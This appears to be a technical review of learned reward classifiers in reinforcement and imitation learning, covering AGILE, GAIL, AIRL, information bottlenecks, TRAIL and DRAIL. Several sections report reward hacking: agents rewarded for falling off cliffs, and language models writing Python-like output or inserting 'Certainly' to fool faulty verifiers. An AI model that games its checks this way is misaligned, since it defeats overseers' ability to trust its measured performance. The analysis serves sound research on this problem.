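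They reason that a false positive teaches the agent to return to the wrong place, while an agent that misses some rewards can still learn from the others. They then designed a reward with no false positives, which is positive only if the robot's observation exactly matches the goal image. In simulated tasks, including pushing a rope into a given shape, this reward had many false negatives but did nearly as well as the true reward.

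It worked because of *goal relabelling*. After an attempt, the algorithm treats a position the arm reached as if it had been the target, which turns a failure into a correct example of success. The arm in the error test also used goal relabelling, so it already had a supply of positive rewards, and extra false ones could add little.

Huang and colleagues studied rewards from vision-language models, which compare what an agent does on screen with a written instruction. They tested agents in the games Montezuma's Revenge and Crafter, which resembles Minecraft, and on a navigation task in Minigrid. Agents rewarded by one such model scored on average 49% lower than an agent that instead got a bonus for seeing new things, and agents rewarded by another scored 41% lower. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards even for falling off cliffs.

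To separate the effects of false negatives and false positives, the researchers built two artificial rewards. One omitted a percentage of the correct places, while the other kept them all but added a small one-off reward of 0.1 over the same percentage of the map. False positives reduced the final score more, but the comparison is uneven. A map has far more ordinary places than rewarding ones, so 10% of the map amounts to many more errors than 10% of the correct places.

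A further test in Montezuma's Revenge shows more about which false positives do harm. The agent had to get through three rooms, and all four versions in the table had a novelty bonus. The last column measures total reward over all of training, so a higher number means faster learning.

| Additional reward | Reached the goal | Area under the learning curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.550 |
| Correct intermediate targets, in order | 100% | 0.608 |
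| The same, plus small rewards near each target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Intermediate targets in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

Intermediate rewards can help when they are correct. Without the novelty bonus, the agent never reached the goal on its own but always reached it when given the correct targets. However, the agents in the table could already solve the game without additional rewards, so false positives could help little, as in the experiment by Lin and colleagues. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding partly correct behaviour may aid exploration in some cases. The same question arises when language models judge answers.

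### Where the errors lie and how long they last

The false positives in the third row of the table were close to the targets on the screen but not in the number of moves still needed, so they don't contradict the corridor example. An agent that falls off a cliff beside a ladder may pass within the rewarded radius without getting any nearer to finishing. In the fourth row, the agent kept trying to "walk left to the door" before it had the key. Fournier and colleagues had warned in 2018 that two positions can be close in space and still require quite different behaviour. A false positive helps if the behaviour that earns it is also a step towards succeeding, which distance alone doesn't guarantee.

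Random errors, like those Lin and colleagues studied, don't favour any particular behaviour. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses their effect on language models that learn from right-or-wrong grades. It defines J as the share of correct answers the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In their model, training improves the policy if J is above 0 and makes it worse if J is below 0, and a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. They found the same turning point when they added artificial errors to the grades of a small language model learning to write Python. Such random errors can slow learning but not speed it up, so if false positives did help AGILE, they must have had some useful pattern.

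J weights the two kinds of error equally, which seems to contradict Lin and colleagues. The corridor example suggests why the errors might differ in effect. If 10% of failures are rewarded, 64 attempts by an untrained policy produce about six false rewards and one true one. If instead 10% of successes go unrewarded, the same number of attempts produces an average of 0.9 true rewards and no false ones. J is 0.9 in both cases, and the average update is the same, but in a small batch the false rewards obscure the effect of the true one.

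The other difference is whether anything corrects the error. Huang and colleagues did not retrain their vision-language models while the agent learned, so an agent rewarded for reaching a cliff early on could keep being rewarded for it. A robot can exploit a fixed classifier in the same way. Errors may do more harm when they depend on the policy's own behaviour. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) reports that, when a language model's rewards come from its own judgements, such errors do substantially more harm than the same amount of independent error. It also reports that false positives were much more damaging than false negatives when the total amount of error was the same.

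In joint training, the classifier's errors also depend on the policy, but the dependence can work in the agent's favour. When the agent exploits a false positive, it fills the classifier's buffer with examples of that state, all labelled as failures. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *MURAL*, built this fading leniency into a classifier on purpose. Their method fits the classifier twice for each state, once with the state labelled a success and once with it labelled a failure, and compares how well each label fits. If the classifier treats every state separately, a state that is not among the success examples gets a reward of

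1 / (N + 2),

where N is the number of times the agent has visited it. A new state earns 0.5, and after 98 visits it earns 0.01. In practice the classifier generalises between states, so those that resemble successes keep a higher reward. The method learned faster than one with an ordinary classifier on mazes and simulated robot tasks.

The ordinary classifier in that comparison also trained on the agent's latest behaviour as negatives, but it still produced a misleading reward. It favoured states that were horizontally close to the goal, and the agent got stuck there. Fresh negatives therefore do not guarantee that an error will disappear in time. AGILE's filter could even preserve some errors, because it discards the examples the classifier scores highest, and these are likely to include exploited false positives. Bahdanau and colleagues warn that discarding too much may remove the most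 informative negatives.

The repeated visits that correct false positives also lower the reward for real successes. In Li and colleagues' formula, a state that appears G times among the success examples has a reward of (G + 1) / (N + G + 2) after the agent has visited it N times. If the state appears ten times in the examples, its reward falls from 0.92 before the agent's first visit to 0.10 after a hundred visits.

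## How later successes come to be labelled as failures

Once AGILE's agent begins to succeed, its successes go into the classifier's buffer of negatives along with its failures. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* describes this as a fundamental limitation. As the policy improves, more of the negatives are really successes, so the classifier becomes less accurate and the policy then gets worse.

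### The best classifier's score for a success

Suppose each batch contains as many expert examples as agent examples, and a share f of the agent's examples are successes. Suppose also that the agent's successes are distributed like the expert's. A kind of success that makes up a share q of the expert's data then makes up fq of the agent's. The formula for the best classifier from Goodfellow and colleagues gives

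D = q / (q + fq) = 1 / (1 + f).

These are the scores from the brick-stacking example, which never fall below 1/2, so the ideal classifier produces no false-negative rewards here.

Real agents have habits, though. If the agent favours some kind of success k times as much as the expert does, that kind makes up fkq of the agent's data, and its best score is

D = 1 / (1 + fk).

This score is below 0.5 when fk exceeds 1. With f = 0.6 and k = 2, it is 1/2.2, or 0.45, so the ideal classifier labels the agent's favourite successes as failures even though the agent still fails in 40% of its examples. As the agent improves, a weaker habit is enough to cause this. The score crosses 0.5 at k = 1.67 when f is 0.6, and at k = 1.11 when f is 0.9.

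k is almost always above 1 for some kind of success, because the shares of the different kinds add up to 100% for both the agent and the expert. If one kind makes up a smaller share of the agent's successes than of the expert's, another kind must make up a larger share. AGILE's reward also gives the agent little reason to vary its successes, since every state that scores above 0.5 earns the same reward of 1.

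The habit may have nothing to do with the task. In GridLU-Arrangements, Bahdanau and colleagues counted a finished shape as correct with the agent standing on any of the 25 cells. If the expert examples use all 25 equally, the agent stands on one of the shape's four blocks in 16% of them. An agent that puts down the last block and stays there is on a block every time, which makes k 6.25. The best classifier would score its finished shapes below 0.5 as soon as they made up more than 16% of its data. The agent could win back the reward by stepping off the block, but it would have learned where to stand and nothing about building shapes. (This is an illustration. Bahdanau and colleagues did not report such behaviour.)

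All of this assumes unlimited data. With a limited set of demonstrations, the classifier can also learn quirks that identify those particular examples. Żołna and colleagues argue that it must do so once the agent is perfect, because nothing else would lower its loss. The agent's successes could then score as low as its failures, even if the agent has no habits of its own.

### From a lower score to a worse policy

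What the agent loses depends on how the system turns the score into a reward. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), which uses the reward log D − log(1 − D). For the best classifier, this equals log(p_expert / p_agent) (*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, 2019). The reward for a success is therefore −log(fk). The table compares this reward in three systems.

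| fk | D | AGILE | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1 | 2.40 | 2.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| 1.2 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.61 | −0.18 |
| 2.0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.41 | −0.69 |

With GAIL's reward, an overproduced success still earns more than a failure, which the ideal classifier scores 0. With AGILE's reward, both earn the same. AIRL's reward is still higher for a success than for a failure, but when it is negative, the agent can benefit from ending the episode early. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) suggest in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* that this is why AIRL did poorly on a set of small video games.

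Chirra and colleagues also had a language model search for a better formula. The best one it found keeps the reward between 0 and 1 and lowers it smoothly, so a success with an fk of 1.2 would earn about 0.19. On the game used for the search, agents trained with this formula scored 12.5% higher than agents trained with GAIL's. The researchers think the new formula helps mainly by giving almost no reward for near-random behaviour. The result is good evidence that the choice of formula matters, but it is not direct evidence about mislabelled successes.

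In AGILE, the problem can feed on itself:

1. The policy improves and the agent spends more of its time in goal states, so f rises.
2. Those states enter the buffer as negatives, and the classifier's scores for the agent's most common successes fall below 0.5.
3. The reward for these successes drops from 1 to 0. A3C compares each return with a prediction based on past returns, so these successes now count as worse than expected, and training makes them less likely.
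4. The agent does something else. This may be a different kind of success that still earns a reward, or a failure that the classifier wrongly accepts. If nothing earns a reward, only the bonus for randomness is left to shape the policy.
5. Successes become rarer in the buffer, their scores recover, and the policy can learn them again.

The last step acts as a brake, so the success rate is more likely to swing repeatedly or stall than to collapse permanently. But the brake acts with a delay, because the buffer keeps old successes for a while. If the 500 million training steps are a total for all sixteen workers, and the workers run equally fast, replacing the buffer's 100,000 states takes about 1.6 million steps.

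*Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) reasonably defends using the agent's behaviour as a negative signal, since the agent is suboptimal for the overwhelming majority of training. But a suboptimal agent can still succeed often. If it fails one time in three, most of its final states are successes that are labelled as failures.

### Does a score of 1/2 just mean that imitation has succeeded?

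In the theory behind GAIL, the goal is a score of 1/2 everywhere. Fu, Luo and Levine accept that this makes GAIL's classifier unsuitable as a reward function, but add that GAIL is meant only to recover the expert's policy. On this view the fading reward is harmless, because it fades only once the policy has nothing more to learn from it.

This is a good defence of GAIL as a method of imitation. It is weaker when the aim is to complete a task, because an agent can succeed every time without succeeding in the same mix of ways as the expert. An agent that always builds its line of blocks along the same wall has followed the instruction, but training can still push the classifier to give it a lower score.

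The policy also has to keep matching the expert once it does so. Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) prove in *C-GAIL* that it doesn't if GAIL's objective includes the bonus for randomness. When every score is 1/2, every action earns the same reward, so only the bonus influences the policy, and the policy drifts away from the expert's. Without the bonus the policy would stay the same, but they consider the bonus essential for exploration. The theorem doesn't establish how far the policy drifts, and as it moves away the classifier can detect the difference again and pull it back.

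Luo, Pearce and colleagues tested a popular variant of GAIL on simulated robots. On Reacher, its return continued to spike after reaching the expert's level, and on a two-legged walking task it oscillated throughout training. They then added a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between the score D and 1/2, which reduced the range of the oscillation on the walking task more than threefold. Since the penalty pushes scores towards 1/2, a score near 1/2 can't be harmful in itself for GAIL. It is a greater risk for AGILE, because AGILE's reward switches off at exactly 0.5.

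A score near 1/2 doesn't prove that imitation succeeded either. *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) trained GAIL on a simulation of Klask, a tabletop game in which two players use magnetic pegs to knock a ball into each other's goal. The classifier's accuracy was 55–60% and its loss was about 0.68, where guessing gives 50% and 0.69. By these measures the imitation was nearly perfect, but the agent played badly and mostly drifted towards the centre of the board.

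The agent had also learned to move its peg at the maximum speed setting of 1.0 metres per second on 99.65% of steps, while the expert's commands stayed within 0.2. A classifier that paid attention to speed should have separated them almost perfectly, so the low accuracy probably reflects a weak classifier. Part of the reason may be that the researchers paused the classifier's training whenever its accuracy on the agent's data exceeded 75%. Sohm and colleagues warn that the difference in speed complicates their results, and they don't present the failure as a general limitation of GAIL. Still, Goodfellow and colleagues' theorem is about the best possible classifier, and a user who sees a score of 1/2 can't tell whether the policy is good or the classifier is bad. (Near-chance accuracy doesn't make a reward useless, though, and some judges of language models' answers remain helpful there.)

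### How AGILE filters its negatives

Bahdanau and colleagues address this with a filter that discards the highest-scored examples, which may be successes, and keeps a share ρ, the anticipated negative rate. To get 128 negatives with ρ = 25%, the system should draw 512 examples and discard the 384 with the highest scores. This calculation follows the paper's main text. The pseudocode divides by 1 − ρ where it should divide by ρ, so it would draw 171 examples and keep only 43, although the stated number is 128.

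If the ranking is perfect, every success is above every failure. Out of 100 examples, 100f are successes, the filter removes 100(1 − ρ) from the top, and 100ρ remain. The share of successes among the remaining negatives is therefore

max(0, (f − (1 − ρ)) / ρ).

With f = 0.8, this gives:

| ρ | Successes among the negatives | Best score for a success, if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no filter) | 80% | 0.56 |
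| 50% | 60% | 0.63 |
| 25% | 20% | 0.83 |

The last column assumes that the filter leaves a typical mix of successes, which is optimistic. The filter removes the highest-scored successes first, which are the ones the agent produces less often than the expert does, so a moderate filter can fail to help those with lower scores. Suppose the expert's successes are half type A and half type B, while three-quarters of the agent's are type A. With f = 0.8, 100 examples contain 60 of type A, 20 of type B and 20 failures. At ρ = 50%, the filter removes all 20 of type B and 30 of type A. Type A still makes up 60% of the remaining examples, so its best score is still 0.45. At ρ = 25%, only five of type A remain beside the 20 failures, and the score rises to 0.71.

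Early in training, the filter discards many useful examples. If only 1% of the agent's data are successes, a sample of 512 contains about five, and the other 379 examples that the filter discards are true failures. They are also the failures that the classifier scores as most like successes, such as a red circle east of the blue square when the instruction specified north. These near misses, correctly labelled, are the most useful examples for training the classifier, so Bahdanau and colleagues recommend tuning ρ for each task.

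Ideally, ρ would start near 100% and shrink as the agent improved. But setting it that way requires an estimate of the agent's success rate, which AGILE doesn't have. (Positive-unlabelled learning, which researchers applied to this problem from 2019, makes that estimate an explicit part of the classifier's loss.)

### What happened at different settings

In preliminary experiments, using no filter (ρ = 100%) clearly impaired the classifier's ability to learn a correct reward. On GridLU-Relations, the best setting was 25%, which kept the agent's performance stable. With larger values, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance declined after 100–200 million steps, or roughly three to seven million episodes.

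This result fits the calculation. A larger ρ keeps more near misses among the negatives, which helps early, but also more successes, which hurts later. The curves alone don't prove that mislabelled successes caused the decline, because ρ changes the whole mix of negatives. Żołna and colleagues later tested this explanation directly by using the true reward to remove those successes.

A rough estimate suggests why 25% worked so well. Two random cells on a five-by-five grid are 3.2 moves apart on average. To put one block next to another, a skilled agent walks about 3.2 cells, picks up the block, carries it about 3.2 cells and puts it down, which takes about 8.4 steps. It can then spend the remaining 21.6 steps of the episode in a goal state. In the quarter of tasks where the agent only has to move itself, it reaches the goal in about 3.2 steps. An agent that has mastered the tasks therefore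 spends about 76% of its time in goal states, so the true share of negatives is about 24%, close to the 25% setting.

If this is right, a good value of ρ depends on details unrelated to the instructions, such as episode length. In episodes of 60 steps, the same agent would spend about 88% of its time in goal states. With ρ = 25%, about half of the negatives would then be successes, even if the filter ranked states perfectly. Finding a better value by trial and error would require a program that checks success.

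### Why AGILE missed so few successes

Bahdanau and colleagues found that AGILE's false-negative rewards always stayed below 3%. When ρ was too large, false positives increased instead. This doesn't fit the explanation so far. If mislabelled successes teach the classifier to reject success, false negatives should have become common as performance declined.

The paper doesn't explain this, so what follows is inference. The formula predicts few false-negative rewards as long as fk is below 1. GridLU places the blocks and the agent at random, which spreads the agent's successes over the whole grid, so k may have stayed close to 1 for most of them. That would explain the low number of false-negative rewards but not the decline.

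A second possibility is that changes in the policy hid the errors. Bahdanau and colleagues counted errors on the agent's own behaviour during training. The agent learns to avoid successes that stop earning rewards, so those errors disappear from the count, while it repeats failures that earn rewards, so those errors appear more often. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in language models trained with deliberately faulty checks of their answers. In one experiment, the check rejected every correct answer written in English. Its false-negative rate started near 100% and fell quickly, although the check never changed, because the models learned to write correct answers that it accepted. In another, the check accepted answers that were nearly right, and the false-positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 training steps.

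The third possibility is that the classifier had too few real failures to learn from. By the estimate above, a skilled agent's successes would make up about half of the negatives at ρ = 50%, but only about one in twenty at ρ = 25%. At the larger value, the classifier would spend much of its training separating the expert's successes from the agent's, which it can only do through irrelevant details such as where the agent stands. A failure that shares those details with the expert's examples could then score above 0.5. This would explain why false positives grew when ρ was too large. It would also mean that false-negative *labels* can cause false-positive *rewards*, so a low rate of missed successes would be weak evidence that the labels are harmless.

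These explanations are compatible, but scoring a fixed set of successes and failures with the reward model at regular intervals during training could have helped distinguish them. If the policy's behaviour had been masking the reward model's errors, the reward model would have labelled many successes in that set as failures.

### Are missed successes dangerous at all?

A May 2026 study by Egashira and colleagues also suggests that the worry may be exaggerated. They gave language models sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and rewarded correct answers. A *verifier* is a program or fixed model that checks whether an answer is correct. Theirs was exact, so they could add errors of their choice and still measure the models' true performance. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, using 64 new questions per step and four answers per question. Before training, both models answered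 about 20% of questions correctly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 fresh questions after training.

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of all correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers without that marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
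| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

False negatives barely lowered Qwen's performance, but OLMo lost 13.5 points in one case and about nine in another. Egashira and colleagues interpret OLMo's losses as delayed learning, though only a longer run could confirm that it would have caught up. False positives did much more harm. Those tied to the word "python" ruined both models because they learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number.

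Even the ban on English only slowed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive words that fooled the language detector. Once a model found answers that the verifier accepted, it could keep improving at arithmetic.

In joint training, that way out is only temporary. If Qwen had faced a classifier that trained on its latest answers as negatives, its Chinese answers would have become common among the negatives and started to lose their reward too. Suppose the expert's successes are again half type A and half type B, and the agent succeeds 90% of the time, always with type A. The best classifier gives type A a score of 0.36 and type B, which the agent never produces, a score of 1. If the agent switches entirely to type B, the scores swap. With a cut-off at 0.5, both types keep their reward only while type A makes up between 44% and 56% of the agent's successes, so the agent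 has to stay close to the expert's mixture to avoid losing rewards it has already learned to earn.

The worst case is an agent that can't produce type B at all. It succeeds nine times out of ten and gets no reward for it. In Rad and colleagues' model of noisy graders, J is then 0. If the classifier also accepts any of the agent's failures, J is negative, and the model predicts that training makes the policy worse. By contrast, a fixed verifier that accepts half of all correct answers and no incorrect ones has a J of 0.5 throughout training. Egashira and colleagues mention a similar exception, which is that a model can't learn anything useful in a domain where the verifier rejects every answer.

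Retraining the classifier also helps, because it should soon remove the reward for exploited false positives such as the meaningless Python code. But the classifier cannot distinguish that code from a correct answer the model has just learned to give, because both have the same label.

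## Limiting what the classifier can learn, from 2018

Wrong labels, which the AGILE paper blamed for the method's decline, cannot by themselves push the ideal classifier's score for a success below 1/2. For the score to fall further, the classifier has to tell the agent's successes from the expert's, and the differences between them are often irrelevant to the task, such as the lighting, a scratch on the gripper or the position of an unused block. On this view, the underlying problem is overfitting, and the solution is to restrict what the classifier can learn.

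*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) explains that as the agent improves, the classifier has to rely increasingly on irrelevant details. The agent can't control some of these, such as the brightness of the image, so it can't recover the lost reward by changing its policy.

The best evidence for this view comes from Żołna and colleagues, who trained a simulated robot arm to lift a red block, using 100 human demonstrations. GAIL could learn this, but it failed when they added two blocks that had nothing to do with the task. The classifier had reached perfect accuracy by memorising where the blocks stood at the start of each demonstration. The agent hardly ever succeeded with the extra blocks, so mislabelled successes can't explain the failure. A version of GAIL that had done badly with the extra blocks did much better when the researchers started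 the agent's training episodes with the blocks in positions copied from the demonstrations, even though the labelling rule was the same.

They also tested a reward of 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every agent frame, which is what a perfectly accurate classifier would give. The agent could still learn a little because its training memory included the demonstrations. It earned about half as much as their best method on plain lifting and less than 5 points out of 200 with the extra blocks.

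### A limit on information

Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, restrict how much the classifier can find out about each state. An encoder network turns the state x into a mean and a spread for each of 128 numbers. The system draws a random code z from those distributions, and the classifier computes D from z alone. Training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss under the constraint

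average of KL( E(z|x) ‖ r(z) ) ≤ I_c.

E(z|x) is the distribution of codes for state x, and r(z) is a standard bell curve that is the same for every state. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far E(z|x) departs from r(z). If it is zero for every state, the code contains no information about x. Its average over equal numbers of expert and agent states is an upper bound on the information that z carries about x. Separating two equally common classes perfectly takes one bit, so a limit below one bit makes perfect separation impossible. Peng and colleagues set the limit, I_c, to 0.5.

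For example, suppose the encoder uses one number, with a mean of +1 for expert states, −1 for agent states and a standard deviation of 1. The divergence is 1²/2 = 0.5 nats (about 0.72 bits), which uses up the whole allowance. The two sets of codes overlap, so the best classifier is right only 84% of the time, even if the original images were perfectly separable. It gives a score of 0.88 at the expert's mean and 0.12 at the agent's. An agent state that looks slightly more like the expert's can therefore earn a slightly higher reward.

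The strength of the constraint adjusts itself during training. The loss includes the term β(KL − I_c), and after each step the system updates

β ← max(0, β + α(KL − I_c)),

where α is a small step size. The penalty grows while the code carries too much information and shrinks when it carries less than the limit. With a small fixed β, the method did no better than GAIL. With a large one, the agent learned quickly at first but ended up worse.

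Peng and colleagues tested this on a simulated humanoid that had to copy a single motion-capture clip of an actor. The table gives the average error in its joint angles, in radians, over three runs. A *gradient penalty* discourages the classifier from changing its score sharply between similar inputs.

| Reward | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
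| GAIL, noise added to the inputs | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| GAIL, gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Information bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Bottleneck and gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Written by hand | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The bottleneck at least halved GAIL's error on the four acrobatic skills and brought it fairly close to the error of a policy trained with a handwritten reward. When the demonstration was a video of a running figure instead of joint angles, the humanoid learned to run only with the bottleneck.

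Another of their experiments is less clear. They learned a reward in a maze with two internal walls and reused it in the mirror image of that maze. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning scored −0.2, and adding the bottleneck raised this to 74.0. But with the random code and no information limit, the score was still 62.3, and the results varied by more than 30 points between runs. Most of the improvement may therefore not have come from the limit.

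### Smaller networks and distorted images

A simpler restriction is to train a tiny classifier on fixed image features, as Reed and colleagues did in *Visual Imitation with a Minimal Adversary* (2018). The features came either from a network with random weights or from the part of the agent that predicts returns. Żołna and colleagues found that the random features worked reasonably well on lifting with extra blocks, though the classifier could still overfit later in training.

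Other restrictions act on the classifier's weights. *Spectral normalisation* limits how far each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs, much as AGILE's weight clipping does for each unit. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, compared such methods by training more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated control tasks. Spectral normalisation did best overall, but two standard ways to reduce overfitting, weight decay and randomly switching off parts of the network, were only a little worse. Restrictions helped little or not at all on the four easiest tasks. They mattered more with human demonstrations, which also worked better with smaller classifiers. Orsini and colleagues suspect that human quirks are easier to overfit to, though they had only two tasks with human data.

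The same restriction can also do harm. When Chirra and colleagues tested four such restrictions on three small video games, none improved GAIL's overall score, and spectral normalisation cut it from 0.85 to 0.32, where 1 is the expert's level. With the reward formula that their search had found, weight decay raised the score from 0.80 to 0.96. They took their settings from Orsini and colleagues' study of very different tasks, so better tuning might have helped. Still, the effect of a restriction depends on the reward formula and the task.

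*Image augmentation* changes the classifier's data rather than the classifier itself. Żołna and colleagues randomly altered the brightness, contrast and colour of the images, cropped and rotated them, added noise and sometimes removed a camera. If expert images appear at every brightness, the classifier can no longer use brightness to identify the expert. On plain lifting, augmentation raised the best reward of one GAIL variant from about 115 to 165 out of 200. With the extra blocks, the best reward rose only from about 5 to 30, because a brighter or slightly rotated image still shows where the blocks are.

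Restrictions that don't distinguish relevant features from irrelevant ones generally have this weakness. The classifier needs block positions to detect whether the arm has lifted the red block. Żołna and colleagues add that a strong restriction can make the problem worse, because the irrelevant feature may be easier to learn. If the expert's gripper is dark and the agent's is light, a very small network can detect the colour more easily than it can detect a lifted block.

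### Unlearning the irrelevant differences

Żołna and colleagues' method, TRAIL (Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning), teaches the classifier what to ignore by using two *constraining sets*, one of expert frames and one of agent frames, that differ only in irrelevant ways. The first ten frames of each episode work well because neither the expert nor the agent has done any of the task yet. If the classifier can tell those frames apart, it must be using something like the gripper's colour or the starting positions of the blocks.

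Let G be GAIL's usual cross-entropy loss with the sign reversed, so that a better classifier has a higher G. TRAIL's classifier maximises

G(ordinary frames) − G(constraining frames)

whenever it classifies at least half of the constraining frames correctly, and G(ordinary frames) alone otherwise. The second term reverses the usual training on the early frames, so the classifier unlearns whatever separated them. It can still use differences that appear only later, such as a block in the air.

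TRAIL also includes *actor early stopping*, which restarts an episode when the agent appears to have succeeded. The trigger is a classifier score that stays above the episode's running median for ten consecutive steps. The agent's data then contains few successful frames, while the demonstrations contain many, so the classifier can keep using success to identify the expert.

The researchers compared TRAIL with several other systems on lifting, stacking, stacking a banana and inserting a block. Each task had 100 human demonstrations, and an agent earned one point for each step, out of 200, in which the task was complete. The researchers used these points to measure performance but not to train TRAIL. TRAIL reached the expert's level on all four tasks. GAIL with early stopping did worse than TRAIL on every task and failed completely at insertion, and GAIL without early stopping failed. An agent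 trained on the true reward learned only to lift, probably because it rarely earned points on the other tasks.

On lifting with extra blocks, TRAIL scored about 180, against about 30 for GAIL with early stopping. Both used image augmentation, and without it TRAIL scored only about 10. The constraining sets therefore made a large difference, but not by themselves. The main comparisons don't include a system with constraining sets and no early stopping, so they don't show how well TRAIL would perform if the agent's successes kept entering its data.

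TRAIL depends on finding frames that show only the irrelevant differences. Such frames are easy to find for a scratched gripper, but harder to find when the difference appears only at the end of an attempt, for example when the agent always puts a block down in the same corner.

### Diffusion classifiers and work since 2024

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data, and it does this best on data like its training examples. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DiffAIL*, argued that an ordinary classifier may fail to recognise expert-level behaviour when the agent produces it, and based the score on a diffusion model's error instead. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning*, developed this into a method called DRAIL:

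1. Add random noise to a state-action pair.
2. Have the model estimate the noise twice, once with the label "expert" as an extra input and once with the label "agent".
3. Call the two errors L₊ and L₋, and set D = 1 / (1 + e^−(L₋ − L₊)).

DRAIL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), then simplifies to L₋ − L₊. If L₊, the error with the expert label, is 0.2 and L₋, the error with the agent label, is 0.7, then D is 0.62 and the reward is 0.5. DiffAIL has only one error, L, and its score is e^−L. That score crosses 1/2 at L = 0.69, regardless of where the real boundary between agent and expert lies. Lai and colleagues expect DRAIL's comparison of two errors to help most when the agent behaves much like the expert.

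In a toy task where the expert's actions follow a broken sine wave, GAIL's classifier overfitted to the demonstrations. DRAIL's learned scores fell gradually with distance from the curve, which gives a policy that has strayed some indication of how to return. The table gives final success rates on three harder tasks, averaged over five runs.

| Task | GAIL | DiffAIL | DRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer through a maze | 69% | 94% | 97% |
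| Push a block to a target | 34% | 94% | 96% |
| Rotate a block in a robot hand | 44% | 97% | 94% |

With a tenth of the demonstration data for the pushing task, DRAIL still succeeded 86% of the time and GAIL 33%. But on a two-legged walking task, plain behavioural cloning did as well as DRAIL. The results are good evidence that a smoother classifier is better for training a policy. They are weaker evidence about mislabelled successes, because DRAIL trains on the same labels as GAIL and the researchers didn't measure how its scores for successful behaviour changed over time.

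*Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) adapts DRAIL to robots that walk and handle objects. *Stack more levels* (2026) uses it to make Super Mario agents play more like people, with 50 human recordings for each of three playing styles. The agents also keep their original training reward, so they don't depend on the classifier alone.

Other recent papers disagree about whether the classifier is too strong or too weak. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) tested a relative of GAIL by pausing the policy's training while the classifier continued to train. The rewards were unstable even though the policy's behaviour had stopped changing, and the paper proposes replacing the classifier altogether. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains language models, warns that a classifier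 updated only once per policy step falls behind the policy and becomes easy to exploit. Its method therefore gives the classifier extra training steps but limits the size of the rewards.

Some theory now supports restriction too. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) penalise both large rewards and changes in the policy. They prove that the gap between agent and expert then shrinks at least as fast as 1/K + 1/N, where K is the number of practice episodes and N the number of demonstrations. However, they measure the gap with the penalties included, so the theorem is about imitation and doesn't guarantee success at a task.

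### When the successes really are alike

Even if a restriction removes every irrelevant difference and the agent's habits no longer matter, the agent's successes still enter the data as negatives, so the classifier's optimal score for a success still falls towards 1/2 as the agent improves.

A restriction has another drawback if it also makes relevant information less reliable. Suppose the expert always succeeds, and the classifier's only input is a success-or-failure signal that is wrong 10% of the time. The values in the table come from the formula for the best classifier and GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D).

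| Agent's success rate | D for a "success" signal | D for a "failure" signal | Difference in reward | Difference with an exact signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.11 | 1.68 | 2.40 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 99% | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.70 |

Blurring the signal removes almost all of success's advantage over failure, because most of the agent's "failure" signals now come from real successes, and the expert's data contain such errors too. A tight restriction can therefore help a struggling agent but leave a skilled one with almost nothing to learn from.

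Restricting the classifier can still delay the point where its score for success falls below 1/2, because a classifier that can't use the lighting or memorise block positions has fewer ways to lower that score. Training the classifier more slowly may also delay this. In Orsini and colleagues' experiments, classifiers without a restriction on their weights did best with a learning rate at least a hundred times lower than the policy's.

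Some methods also change the negative examples. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) addresses the case where the policy becomes expert-like so quickly that the classifier gets few bad actions to train on and may overfit. It adds random noise to the agent's actions before passing them to the classifier. Within each batch, some examples get a lot of noise and others almost none. The paper presents this as regularisation, but a heavily distorted action is also more likely to be a real mistake, so its negative label is more likely to be correct.

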